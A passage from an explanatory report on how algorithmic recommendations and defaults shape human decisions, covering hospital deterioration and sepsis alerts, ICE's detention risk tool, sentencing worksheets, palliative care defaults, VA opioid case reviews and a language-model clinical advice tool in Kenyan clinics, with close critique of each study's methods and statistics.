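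The study covers 9,938 patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022. Patients with high scores are sicker than the rest, so Gallo and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below the alert threshold of 65 with those at or just above it. A slightly different pulse reading could have put a patient in this range on either side of the threshold, but only those who reached it set off an alert.

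The main estimate uses 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the line. At the line, the alert lowered the chance of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points. An escalation here means a call to the rapid-response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The separate estimates are less clear:

| Outcome | Change at a score of 65 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
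|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

Both parts of the combined outcome fell, but neither fall is statistically significant on its own. This is common when researchers split the events in a small sample into rarer types. The result for deaths is consistent with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

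Two of the three escalations are also decisions by staff. If a nurse and doctor have already met at the bedside, they may see no need to call the rapid-response team, so the count of escalations falls even if the patient is no better off. The 10.4 points therefore combine an effect on staff decisions with an effect on patient outcomes. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to help separate the two.

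To check the design, Gallo and colleagues compared patients on either side of the line and found them similar in age and existing illness. Scores did not cluster on one side. Before the alerts began, and on units without them, escalations did not change significantly at 65 (a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1), so some other feature of the score is unlikely to have produced the result.

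Using each patient's highest score creates a subtler problem, because the alert may affect how high the score goes. A patient who would have reached 80 might peak at 66 because staff acted on the alert. The group just above the alert threshold then includes someone sicker than anyone just below it, which makes the alert look less helpful than it was. Gallo and colleagues saw no sign that this happened often.

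The choice of range matters more. The estimate favours the alert at every range used, but when the analysis includes patients more than nine points from the line, the data are also consistent with no effect. The main interval also includes a benefit of one or two points.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to patients with scores near 65, and fewer than 8 percent of patients ever reached that score. Staff may already be at the bedside of a patient with a score of 90 because the patient is so obviously ill, while at a score of 30 there is little risk for an alert to reduce. Multiplying 10.4 points by the number of alerts would therefore probably overstate the benefit. The result also doesn't show that 65 is the best threshold. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the threshold and repeating the analysis each time.

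### Before-and-after studies

Many hospitals have compared patients before and after they switched on a tool. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such evaluations, along with stronger designs.

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that warns emergency nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two US emergency departments. They used 705 days of earlier data to predict how many patients would have died without the tool. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted, and the share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments was 5.0 points higher than predicted.

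The prediction adjusts for seasons and for some differences between patients, but the study had no comparison hospital without the tool. If the departments improved their sepsis care in some other way at about the same time, COMPOSER's estimated effect includes the benefit of that improvement. The results for treatment and mortality are also hard to reconcile. If the tool saved lives only by getting the full set of treatments to more patients, it prevented 38 deaths for every 100 extra patients treated, which seems too many. Either staff also acted faster in ways that this measure misses, or something other than the tool lowered mortality.

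The same weakness affects a larger study of the Epic index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, published in July 2026. According to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after rapid-response teams began to receive alerts. The raw figures imply 24 percent lower odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk shrank the reduction to 18 percent. About a quarter of the apparent benefit therefore arose because the patients treated after the alerts began were less ill to begin with, and unrecorded differences between the groups could account for more.

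Verma and colleagues evaluated CHARTwatch, a Canadian warning system, by comparing 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the system began. The risk of death, excluding patients in palliative care, was 26 percent lower afterwards (a risk ratio of 0.74). They then used 8,470 admissions to other medical units, which had no alerts, to account for changes across the hospital. The risk ratio became 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24, which includes the possibility of no effect.

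Adding the comparison units hardly changed the estimate, so they give little reason to think that a hospital-wide trend explains the fall in deaths. But it did make the estimate less precise. A difference-in-differences estimate includes the chance variation in both groups, and the smaller comparison units had so few deaths that the result is very uncertain. The data are consistent with anything from a halving of deaths to an increase of almost a quarter. The before-and-after figure looked more certain only because it was calculated as if nothing else had changed.

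### Prompt and late responses

Researchers sometimes have data only from hospitals where every clinician receives the alerts, so they compare patients whose clinicians responded promptly with the rest. Adams and colleagues (2022) did this for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which warns of sepsis and requires a clinician to confirm each alert. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, and the analysis covers 6,877 with sepsis. Patients whose clinicians responded promptly had better outcomes. They also got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner, according to Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*.

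The difficulty is that clinicians do not respond promptly at random. Suppose 100 patients have an obvious infection and 10 percent of them will die, while another 100 have a confusing mix of symptoms and 20 percent of them will die. Clinicians confirm 80 of the first group's alerts promptly and 40 of the second's. Even if speed makes no difference to anyone, the results will be:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
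|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 120 | 16 | 13.3% |
| Late response | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |

Prompt responses appear to lower mortality by four points because clinicians recognized the easier cases sooner. If staff rush to the patients who look closest to death, the bias could also make prompt responses look less effective than they are. Adjusting for recorded symptoms removes part of the bias, but clinicians often hesitate for reasons that nobody records, such as how busy the ward is. The study of parole officers in Georgia had the same flaw, because officers chose which parolees received an override.

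Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI tools in live use. Four reported fewer deaths, and three of those were not randomized. The review does not combine the TREWS and COMPOSER mortality estimates because they measure different things.

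A hospital's response rate is weak evidence of how well staff use alerts. At Stanford's threshold, about four in five flagged patients did not get worse in the next six to 18 hours. A doctor who dismissed 80 percent of alerts might have dismissed only the false ones, or might have missed most of the patients in danger. To judge the dismissals, researchers would need to know what happened to those patients and how many could have been helped by earlier treatment. Kosmidis and colleagues ask that future studies report how often clinicians follow and override such tools, and the errors that result.

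### Randomized trials of alerts

In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool and switch it on at different times, in random order, until every site has it. Kaiser's main rollout was also staggered, but the timing was random for only the first three hospitals. Hospitals often accept a stepped-wedge trial more readily than one in which some sites never get the tool.

Scott and colleagues tested a warning of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, in four US children's emergency departments. The software ran silently at each site until that site's start date, when clinicians began to see the warnings. Across 1,331 visits, the share of children who received early sepsis treatment was 39.0 percent in one condition and 38.9 percent in the other. The warnings had no material effect on how soon children received antibiotics or how many went into shock.

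One possible reason is that the trial covered children whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. Even an accurate warning adds little at that point. But the trial was also fairly small. If about half the visits were in each condition, the margin of error on the difference in treatment would be at least five percentage points, so the result does not rule out a modest gain.

Other sepsis trials did find faster treatment. In a randomized study of 598 emergency patients by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), patients whose staff received alerts got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. The alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The alert also went to a pharmacist, who may have sped up treatment. In a Thai trial that Al-Juhani and colleagues describe, 68 percent of patients received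 antibiotics within an hour when staff had alerts, compared with 60 percent when they did not.

Reliable evidence about deaths is scarcer. Shimabukuro and colleagues reported that mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower among intensive care patients whose nurses received machine-learning sepsis alerts. The trial had 142 patients, so the difference was about nine deaths, and chance could easily have exaggerated it.

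Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined the randomized trials from ordinary wards and emergency departments. With alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care (interval 0.61 to 2.31). The ratio for transfers to intensive care was 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52). Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low and stress that the results do not show that the tools are ineffective. The intervals are wide enough to include a benefit as large as Kaiser's.

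The estimate for deaths comes from only two trials. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), Kollef and colleagues studied 571 patients on eight units of a hospital in St. Louis. Software sent alerts about some patients to the rapid-response team and hid the alerts about others. Patients whose alerts reached the team went home sooner but were no less likely to die or to need intensive care.

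In the second trial, CoMET (2026), some beds had a display of the patient's risk and others did not. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with displays. This undermined the comparison, because having sicker patients in those beds could raise the number of deaths there and make the display look harmful even if it helped. The moves also suggest that clinicians valued the display and had their own view of who was in danger before they saw the score.

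Simpler alerts, based on fixed rules, have somewhat more evidence behind them. SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards, was published in 2025 and is described in Critical Care Reviews. When Yin and colleagues added it to their analysis of rule-based alerts, the odds ratio for death fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The interval narrowed to between 0.53 and 1.41, which still includes 1, meaning no effect.

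### CONCERN: showing doctors what worries nurses

CONCERN, the tool with the largest reported benefit in a big randomized trial, measures nurses' judgment. Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before any laboratory result looks abnormal. CONCERN detects these patterns in the records and uses them to predict whether the patient will get worse in the next 24 hours. It shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on a list the whole team sees. Sarah Rossetti, who led the project, told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

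*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) randomized 74 units in four US hospitals. Half of the units displayed the system's icon for a year. The icon did not interrupt anyone's work, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. At any given time in a patient's stay, the risk of death was 36 percent lower on units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55 percent with the icon and 0.95 percent without it, or about one death fewer for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter, although a 2026 correction reduced the estimated difference from about 9 percent to 4 percent.

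Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25 percent with CONCERN, whereas intensive care use appeared to fall at Kaiser and Stanford. Neither change is good or bad in itself, because a transfer can mean that staff failed to prevent a decline or that they noticed one in time. A non-randomized study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York found a pattern similar to CONCERN's. Patients whose teams received alerts were 43 percent more likely to have their care stepped up and significantly less likely to die, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment*.

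In the CONCERN trial, however, the rise in transfers also makes the result for deaths harder to interpret. According to the preprint, the analysis follows each patient only until the first bad event, such as sepsis, an unplanned transfer or death. It therefore counts a death only if no other such event came before it, which gives 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer.

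More transfers can therefore lower the count of deaths without saving anyone. Suppose 100 patients die in each group. Without the icon, 60 of them have an unplanned transfer first, which leaves 40 counted deaths. With the icon, 75 do, which leaves 25. Transfers among these patients rise by 25 percent and counted deaths fall by 38 percent, close to the trial's actual figures, but the same number of people die. The example does not show that this happened, and early transfers may well have saved lives. Counting all deaths in each group, including those after a transfer, would be a better test.

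Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Twelve of the 21 intensive care units in the trial had no icons. If a doctor saw a red icon on a ward and sent the patient to one of those units, a later event there would be counted in the usual-care group. The analysis adjusts for whether a patient was in intensive care, but not for where the patient had come from.

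## Immigration detention and hospital orders: when the default changes

If nobody responds to a hospital alert, ordinary care continues. In other systems, the recommended action goes ahead unless someone stops it, or the reviewer has to justify disagreeing with it. These arrangements can change what happens to people even when the reviewer has the same information and the same power to decide.

### Defaults, presumptions and override burdens

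A default is the outcome that follows if the reviewer does nothing, such as a medical order that software places automatically. A legal presumption is a rule that favours one outcome unless the reviewer finds a reason for another. Kentucky's 2011 law, for example, favoured release without money bail. An override burden is the extra work, written justification or exposure to blame that comes with disagreeing.

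A default determines the outcome of cases that nobody reviews, even if an override takes only one click. A presumption can affect even a reviewer who studies every case, because it changes how strong a reason the law requires to depart from it. A burden can lead a reviewer to accept a recommendation they disagree with.

The effect of making overrides burdensome depends on how strongly the officer disagrees with the recommendation. Let g be how much the officer prefers release to detention in a case, with negative values if the officer prefers detention. Let c be the burden of an override on the officer, measured on the same scale. The officer overrides a recommendation to release only when g is below −c, and a recommendation to detain only when g is above c. When g is between −c and c, the officer follows whatever the system recommends.

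Suppose that, among 100 people, g is above c for 20, below −c for 50 and in between for the other 30. The officer releases 50 people if the system recommends release for everyone, but 20 if it recommends detention for everyone. The officer's opinion of each person and power to release them are the same in both cases.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change of this kind in 2017. Its officers consider flight risk and danger, as bail judges do, when deciding whether to detain or release noncitizens. A tool called the Risk Classification Assessment rates each risk as low, medium or high and recommends a decision, which officers and their supervisors then affirm or override. According to a New York Civil Liberties Union court declaration on ICE's data (NYCLU, 2020), the tool apparently stopped recommending release on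 bond in about February 2015 and release of any kind in about June 2017.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studies the second change using ICE's records of these decisions. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the release recommendation and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

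The cut in referrals matters because referred cases came without a recommendation, so a supervisor had to decide. After the cut, many cases that would have been referred came with a recommendation to detain.

Hausman uses a regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a sudden jump in decisions at the date of the change. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. A gradual hardening of immigration policy would not produce such a sudden drop. But if an order to detain more people had also reached officers that day, the design could not separate its effect from that of the software.

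Officers did little to offset the change. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Afterwards, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, although the tool made far more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people.

The adherence rate would be misleading for this episode because it can rise even as officers release fewer people. Suppose the tool recommends release for 20 of 100 people and detention for 80, and officers reject 12 of the release recommendations and none of the detention recommendations. Officers release eight people, and 88 decisions match the tool. If the tool then recommends detention for all 100 and officers release four, 96 decisions match.

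Hausman suggests that officers followed the tool because they lack independence. Unlike judges, they answer to supervisors who can reverse their overrides. Officers may also have welcomed the change, since they had already been rejecting most release recommendations. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE risk assessments from 2012 to 2016, supports this explanation. It found that later versions of the tool became more punitive after periods when staff disagreed much more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones, so the tool had been moving toward its users' preferences for years. But agreement with the new policy can't explain the whole result, because the drop means ICE detained people it would have released a few days earlier.

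ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores as well as its recommendations, and Hausman cannot separate their effects. The records contain no demographic information, so Hausman cannot test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. The study measures releases but not whether the extra detentions prevented crimes or missed hearings.

ICE made a major policy change by editing software. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as they make other policy changes. NYCLU requested records about the change in July 2018, more than a year after it took effect.

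### Sentencing worksheets with mistakes in them

Because ICE changed several things at once, its records can't be used to isolate a recommendation's influence on people. That requires similar cases with different recommendations, which clerical mistakes can create. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used mistakes in the worksheets that produce advisory sentences in Maryland's circuit courts. People filled in these worksheets by hand, so the study concerns guidelines rather than an automated tool.

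Suppose two defendants have the same offence and record, and the guidelines recommend four years for both, but an error in one worksheet lowers its recommendation to three. Their sentences would be the same on average if judges ignored the worksheets, and a year apart if judges followed them exactly. A three-month gap would mean that the error changed the sentence by a quarter of its own size.

Bushway and colleagues found that the mistakes affected sentences for drug offences and violent crimes, although judges were free to ignore the guidelines. For violent crimes, judges tended to follow a recommendation that was too low but discount one that was too high. They did not treat the two kinds of mistake differently in property and drug cases, which are simpler and more common.

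Judges' uneven response to mistakes in violent cases shows that a reviewer can correct errors in one direction and let through errors in the other. Judges may have checked high recommendations more carefully, or they may have noticed both kinds of mistake and used the mistakenly low recommendations to justify lenient sentences they already preferred. The second explanation resembles Albright's proposal that recommendations protected Kentucky's judges from blame.

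The mistakes had little effect on how long people spent in prison, because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence. A second reviewer also changed the final result at ICE, where supervisors reversed officers' decisions to release people.

This reasoning holds only if the mistakes were accidents. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agreed on a lighter sentence and entered facts to match, the worksheet would look wrong and the sentence would be low, but the worksheet would not have caused the low sentence. Bushway and colleagues found fewer errors among people who had completed more worksheets and in more common types of case, which is expected if most errors were accidental. But this also means errors are concentrated in unfamiliar cases, where judges may depend on the worksheet more than usual.

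### College admissions: a score without a recommendation

The admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested a score that had a much smaller role in decisions. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 to help them decide which applications needed attention. The score came with no recommendation, and no cutoff automatically advanced or rejected applicants.

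The researchers built two models from slightly different years of past admissions data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to display for each applicant. Officers saw only that score and did not know which model produced it, so the experiment did not test what happens when people see how uncertain a prediction is.

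Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically significant. The scores differed by about two levels on average, and the effect did not grow steadily as the gap widened.

The researchers conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, and that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so a one-point rise would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not follow the score mechanically, but it does not rule out a moderate influence.

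Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often. The models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so their scores would have matched the officers' choices to some extent even if nobody had looked at them. The paper nevertheless treats the pattern as a sign that the scores affected decisions.

The researchers can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but disregarded small differences. They suggest that its influence was limited partly because it came without a recommendation or threshold, the officers were experienced, and the files they read were detailed. The experiment didn't vary any of these conditions.

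### Palliative care consultations by default

In hospitals, researchers have changed the default for palliative care consultations, in which specialists relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness and help patients choose treatment that fits their goals. Doctors normally have to order these consultations. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested an electronic record system that ordered them automatically and let clinicians cancel the order.

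In this stepped-wedge trial, 11 US hospitals switched to the default in random order between 2016 and 2018. Patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The main analysis covers 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

With the default, 43.9 percent of patients received a consultation, compared with 16.6 percent under usual care. Consultations also came sooner, after an average of 3.4 days instead of 4.6.

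The default did not significantly change length of stay, the trial's main outcome. The median stay was 0.5 percent shorter with the default (95 percent interval, 3.5 percent shorter to 2.5 percent longer). Courtright and colleagues counted a death as the longest possible stay, so that early deaths would not look like quick recoveries. Deaths in hospital did not change significantly either.

Other decisions about care did change. Patients in the default group had 30 percent higher odds of being discharged to hospice and 40 percent higher odds of having a do-not-resuscitate order. Whether these changes were good depends on what the patients wanted. A writer of the accompanying editorial questioned, in a piece for the podcast GeriPal, whether length of stay was the right measure.

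Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10 percent of the automatic orders, according to *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024), a report from the university that led the trial. But fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist, possibly because hospitals had too few palliative care staff to carry out the orders. The researchers had neither encouraged hospitals to hire more staff nor prevented them from doing so.

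Raeke also reports that the median stay was 9.6 percent shorter among patients who received a consultation only because of the default. These patients made up about 27 percent of the default group, so that reduction would shorten stays across the whole group by roughly 2.6 percent. This is within the trial's margin of error but about five times the overall estimate. The 9.6 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how the researchers modelled these patients, whom they could not identify individually.

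### A default with a request for reasons

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, made referral the default and required clinicians to make an effort to override it. Their algorithm added up points for signs that a patient with advanced cancer needed palliative care. Research staff checked the records of the patients it selected, and the software then notified each patient's clinician that a referral would follow. A clinician who objected had to reply within 48 hours and was asked to give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

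The trial randomly assigned 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee to this system or to usual care. Within 12 weeks, 130 of 296 patients (44 percent) at clinics with the default had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 22 of 266 (8 percent) at the others.

Clinicians opted out for only 31 patients. Their most common reason was that the patient's symptoms or general condition did not justify a referral. Of the other 265 patients, 166 accepted the nurse's offer. The default therefore shifted much of the choice from clinicians to patients.

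The clinicians' silence is harder to interpret, because some may have read the message and agreed while others may never have opened it, and the nurse made the call in both cases. The trial also can't show how much the request for a reason mattered, because every clinic with the default had the request and the nurse too.

The effects on patients were mixed. Among those who died during the trial, 6 of 92 in the default group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 in the other group. Survival was similar in both groups. Parikh and colleagues found no improvement in quality of life, but only 78 patients completed any follow-up survey, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

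### Mandatory reviews for veterans on opioids

A rule can also require human review but not favour any particular decision. In 2018 the US Veterans Health Administration made case reviews mandatory for patients on opioids who had very high risk scores. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year. Staff from different specialties had to review each patient's prescriptions and consider precautions, such as supplying a drug that reverses overdoses.

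At first the mandate covered the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores. In a stepped-wedge trial, each of the 140 medical centres extended it to the top 5 percent on one of two randomly assigned dates in 2019. A patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent had the same score before and after the change, but the system labelled the patient "very high" risk and required a review only afterwards.

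Among 44,042 patients between the two thresholds, the share who received a review rose from 4.2 to 29.8 percent. Even with the mandate, most patients did not get one within the study's four-month follow-up. Recorded overdoses, accidents and other serious events did not change significantly, but deaths appeared to fall in some groups and rise in another:

| Patients | Number | Estimated effect on deaths (95% interval) |
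|---|---|---|
| All patients between the two thresholds | 44,042 | Odds 22% lower (6% to 35% lower) |
| Those on long-term opioid treatment | 10,685 | 3.3 percentage points lower (1.0 to 5.6 lower) |
| Patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder | 28,251 | Odds 74% higher (6% to 187% higher) |

The first result depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 6.9 percent of patients under the mandate died, compared with 6.7 percent of the others. Adjusting for changes over time is standard in stepped-wedge trials, but the researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun. The estimated benefit is also surprisingly large. If it came only from the additional reviews, they prevented about one death for every 18 patients reviewed. The new label may have changed care in other ways, or the estimate may be too high.

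Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, that the mandate lowered the share of long-term patients who stopped receiving opioids by 11 percentage points. Staff were evidently not responding to a high-risk label by simply ending the prescription, which can itself be dangerous.

The increase in deaths among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder points the other way. Rastegar, a physician who commented on the result, suggests that rapid reductions in opioids and a lack of support after diagnosis could explain it. But the analysis that found the increase compared patients by whether their medical centre had extended the mandate, not by whether their own scores required a review. More reviews could also lead to more diagnoses, so patients diagnosed before and after the change may not be comparable.

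The administration also tested whether putting pressure on medical centres would increase the number of reviews. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of the centres, chosen at random, received a notice with an added warning. Centres that did not review at least 97 percent of their very-high-risk patients within six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside support.

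The warning made no detectable difference to completion rates. Among the 89 centres in the analysis, the median centre completed 71 percent of its required reviews. Rogal and colleagues measured these rates from July to September 2018, before the extra oversight would have begun, so they tested the threat of oversight rather than oversight itself.

### Better decisions or more compliance?

Reviewers should override less often when the default is stronger or overriding is more burdensome, but a lower override rate doesn't show whether decisions have improved. Suppose reviewers override 20 of 100 recommendations, 12 rightly and 8 wrongly, and a new burden then cuts overrides to 10. The number of correct decisions rises by six if the 10 deterred overrides include all 8 wrong ones, but falls by six if they include only 2 of them.

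The evidence suggests that ICE officers were complying with the tool. It recommended detention for almost everyone, so they could hardly have learned from it whom to detain. The palliative care defaults instead led specialists to see many patients whom clinicians had not referred but were willing to let them see, which suggests that the earlier low rates came partly from inattention or inconvenience rather than considered refusal. In the cancer trial, however, the patients whom clinicians opted out did not differ meaningfully in their recorded characteristics from those they left in. Only 31 patients were opted out, so this is weak evidence about whether the clinicians chose well.

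Requiring people to justify a decision may matter less than letting a supervisor reverse it. In a randomized trial on opioid prescribing in primary care, asking clinicians to justify a prescription had no significant effect, while emails comparing them with their colleagues reduced long-term opioid use. ICE supervisors did overrule officers. Allegheny County's default also seems to have changed decisions, and rejecting it requires a supervisor's approval.

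These settings differ too much for the comparison to settle the question. A direct test would randomly vary whether the recommended action goes ahead automatically and, separately, whether an override requires a reason or a supervisor's approval. It would also have to track outcomes in every case, including those where nobody overrode the recommendation.

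## Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria: advice from language models

A language model can comment on any part of a case, from a missing temperature reading to an unnecessary antibiotic, so the reviewer can accept some of its advice and reject the rest. A risk score gives the reviewer only one number, and a default gives only one action to accept or stop. In 2025, researchers tested advice from language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics where many patients see a health worker who is not a doctor.

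### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model whenever the officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as diagnosis or medications. The model returns a green, yellow or red flag, usually within three seconds. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

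*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the tool's introduction at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers access. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a one-month introductory period, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent interval, 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

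These ratings have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians also saw only the notes, which were longer when officers had the tool, so an officer who gave the same care but wrote more down could have received a better rating. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

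In a phone call eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, and only about 39 percent of patients answered the call.

### Getting officers to act on the flags

Penda also ran the tool silently for officers without access and recorded the flags they would have seen. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red flag, so showing officers the flags was making little difference.

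Penda then began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, and managers told each officer how their rate of unresolved red flags compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

In the introductory month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4 percent, with an interval from a 3 percent increase to an 11 percent reduction. The larger effect afterwards may not be due only to the coaching, because Penda had also made the tool faster and rewritten its instructions during that month. The 13 percent reduction therefore reflects both an improved tool and a management campaign, and a clinic that only installed the software might get a smaller reduction.

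Officers also seem to have learned from the flags. The share of visits in which the first flag was red did not fall among officers without the tool, but fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers with it. These officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag red.

### A trial that measured treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or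 death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Public accounts differ in which result they report. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the unadjusted percentages.

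The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
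| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,400 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common.

The adjusted interval runs from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher, which Agweyu and colleagues estimate as between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 percent to 1 percent. With only about 100 failures in each group, chance could easily make the two counts differ by 30. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to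 detect a meaningful difference.

The notes did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the diagnosis and the treatment plan each had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating with the tool. But the researchers found no clear change in several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement.

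The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 28 percent of cases and unjustified in the other 716. Officers rejected all of the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of those 716. The physicians may often have faulted officers for acting on only part of good advice.

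### Nigeria: two plans for the same patient

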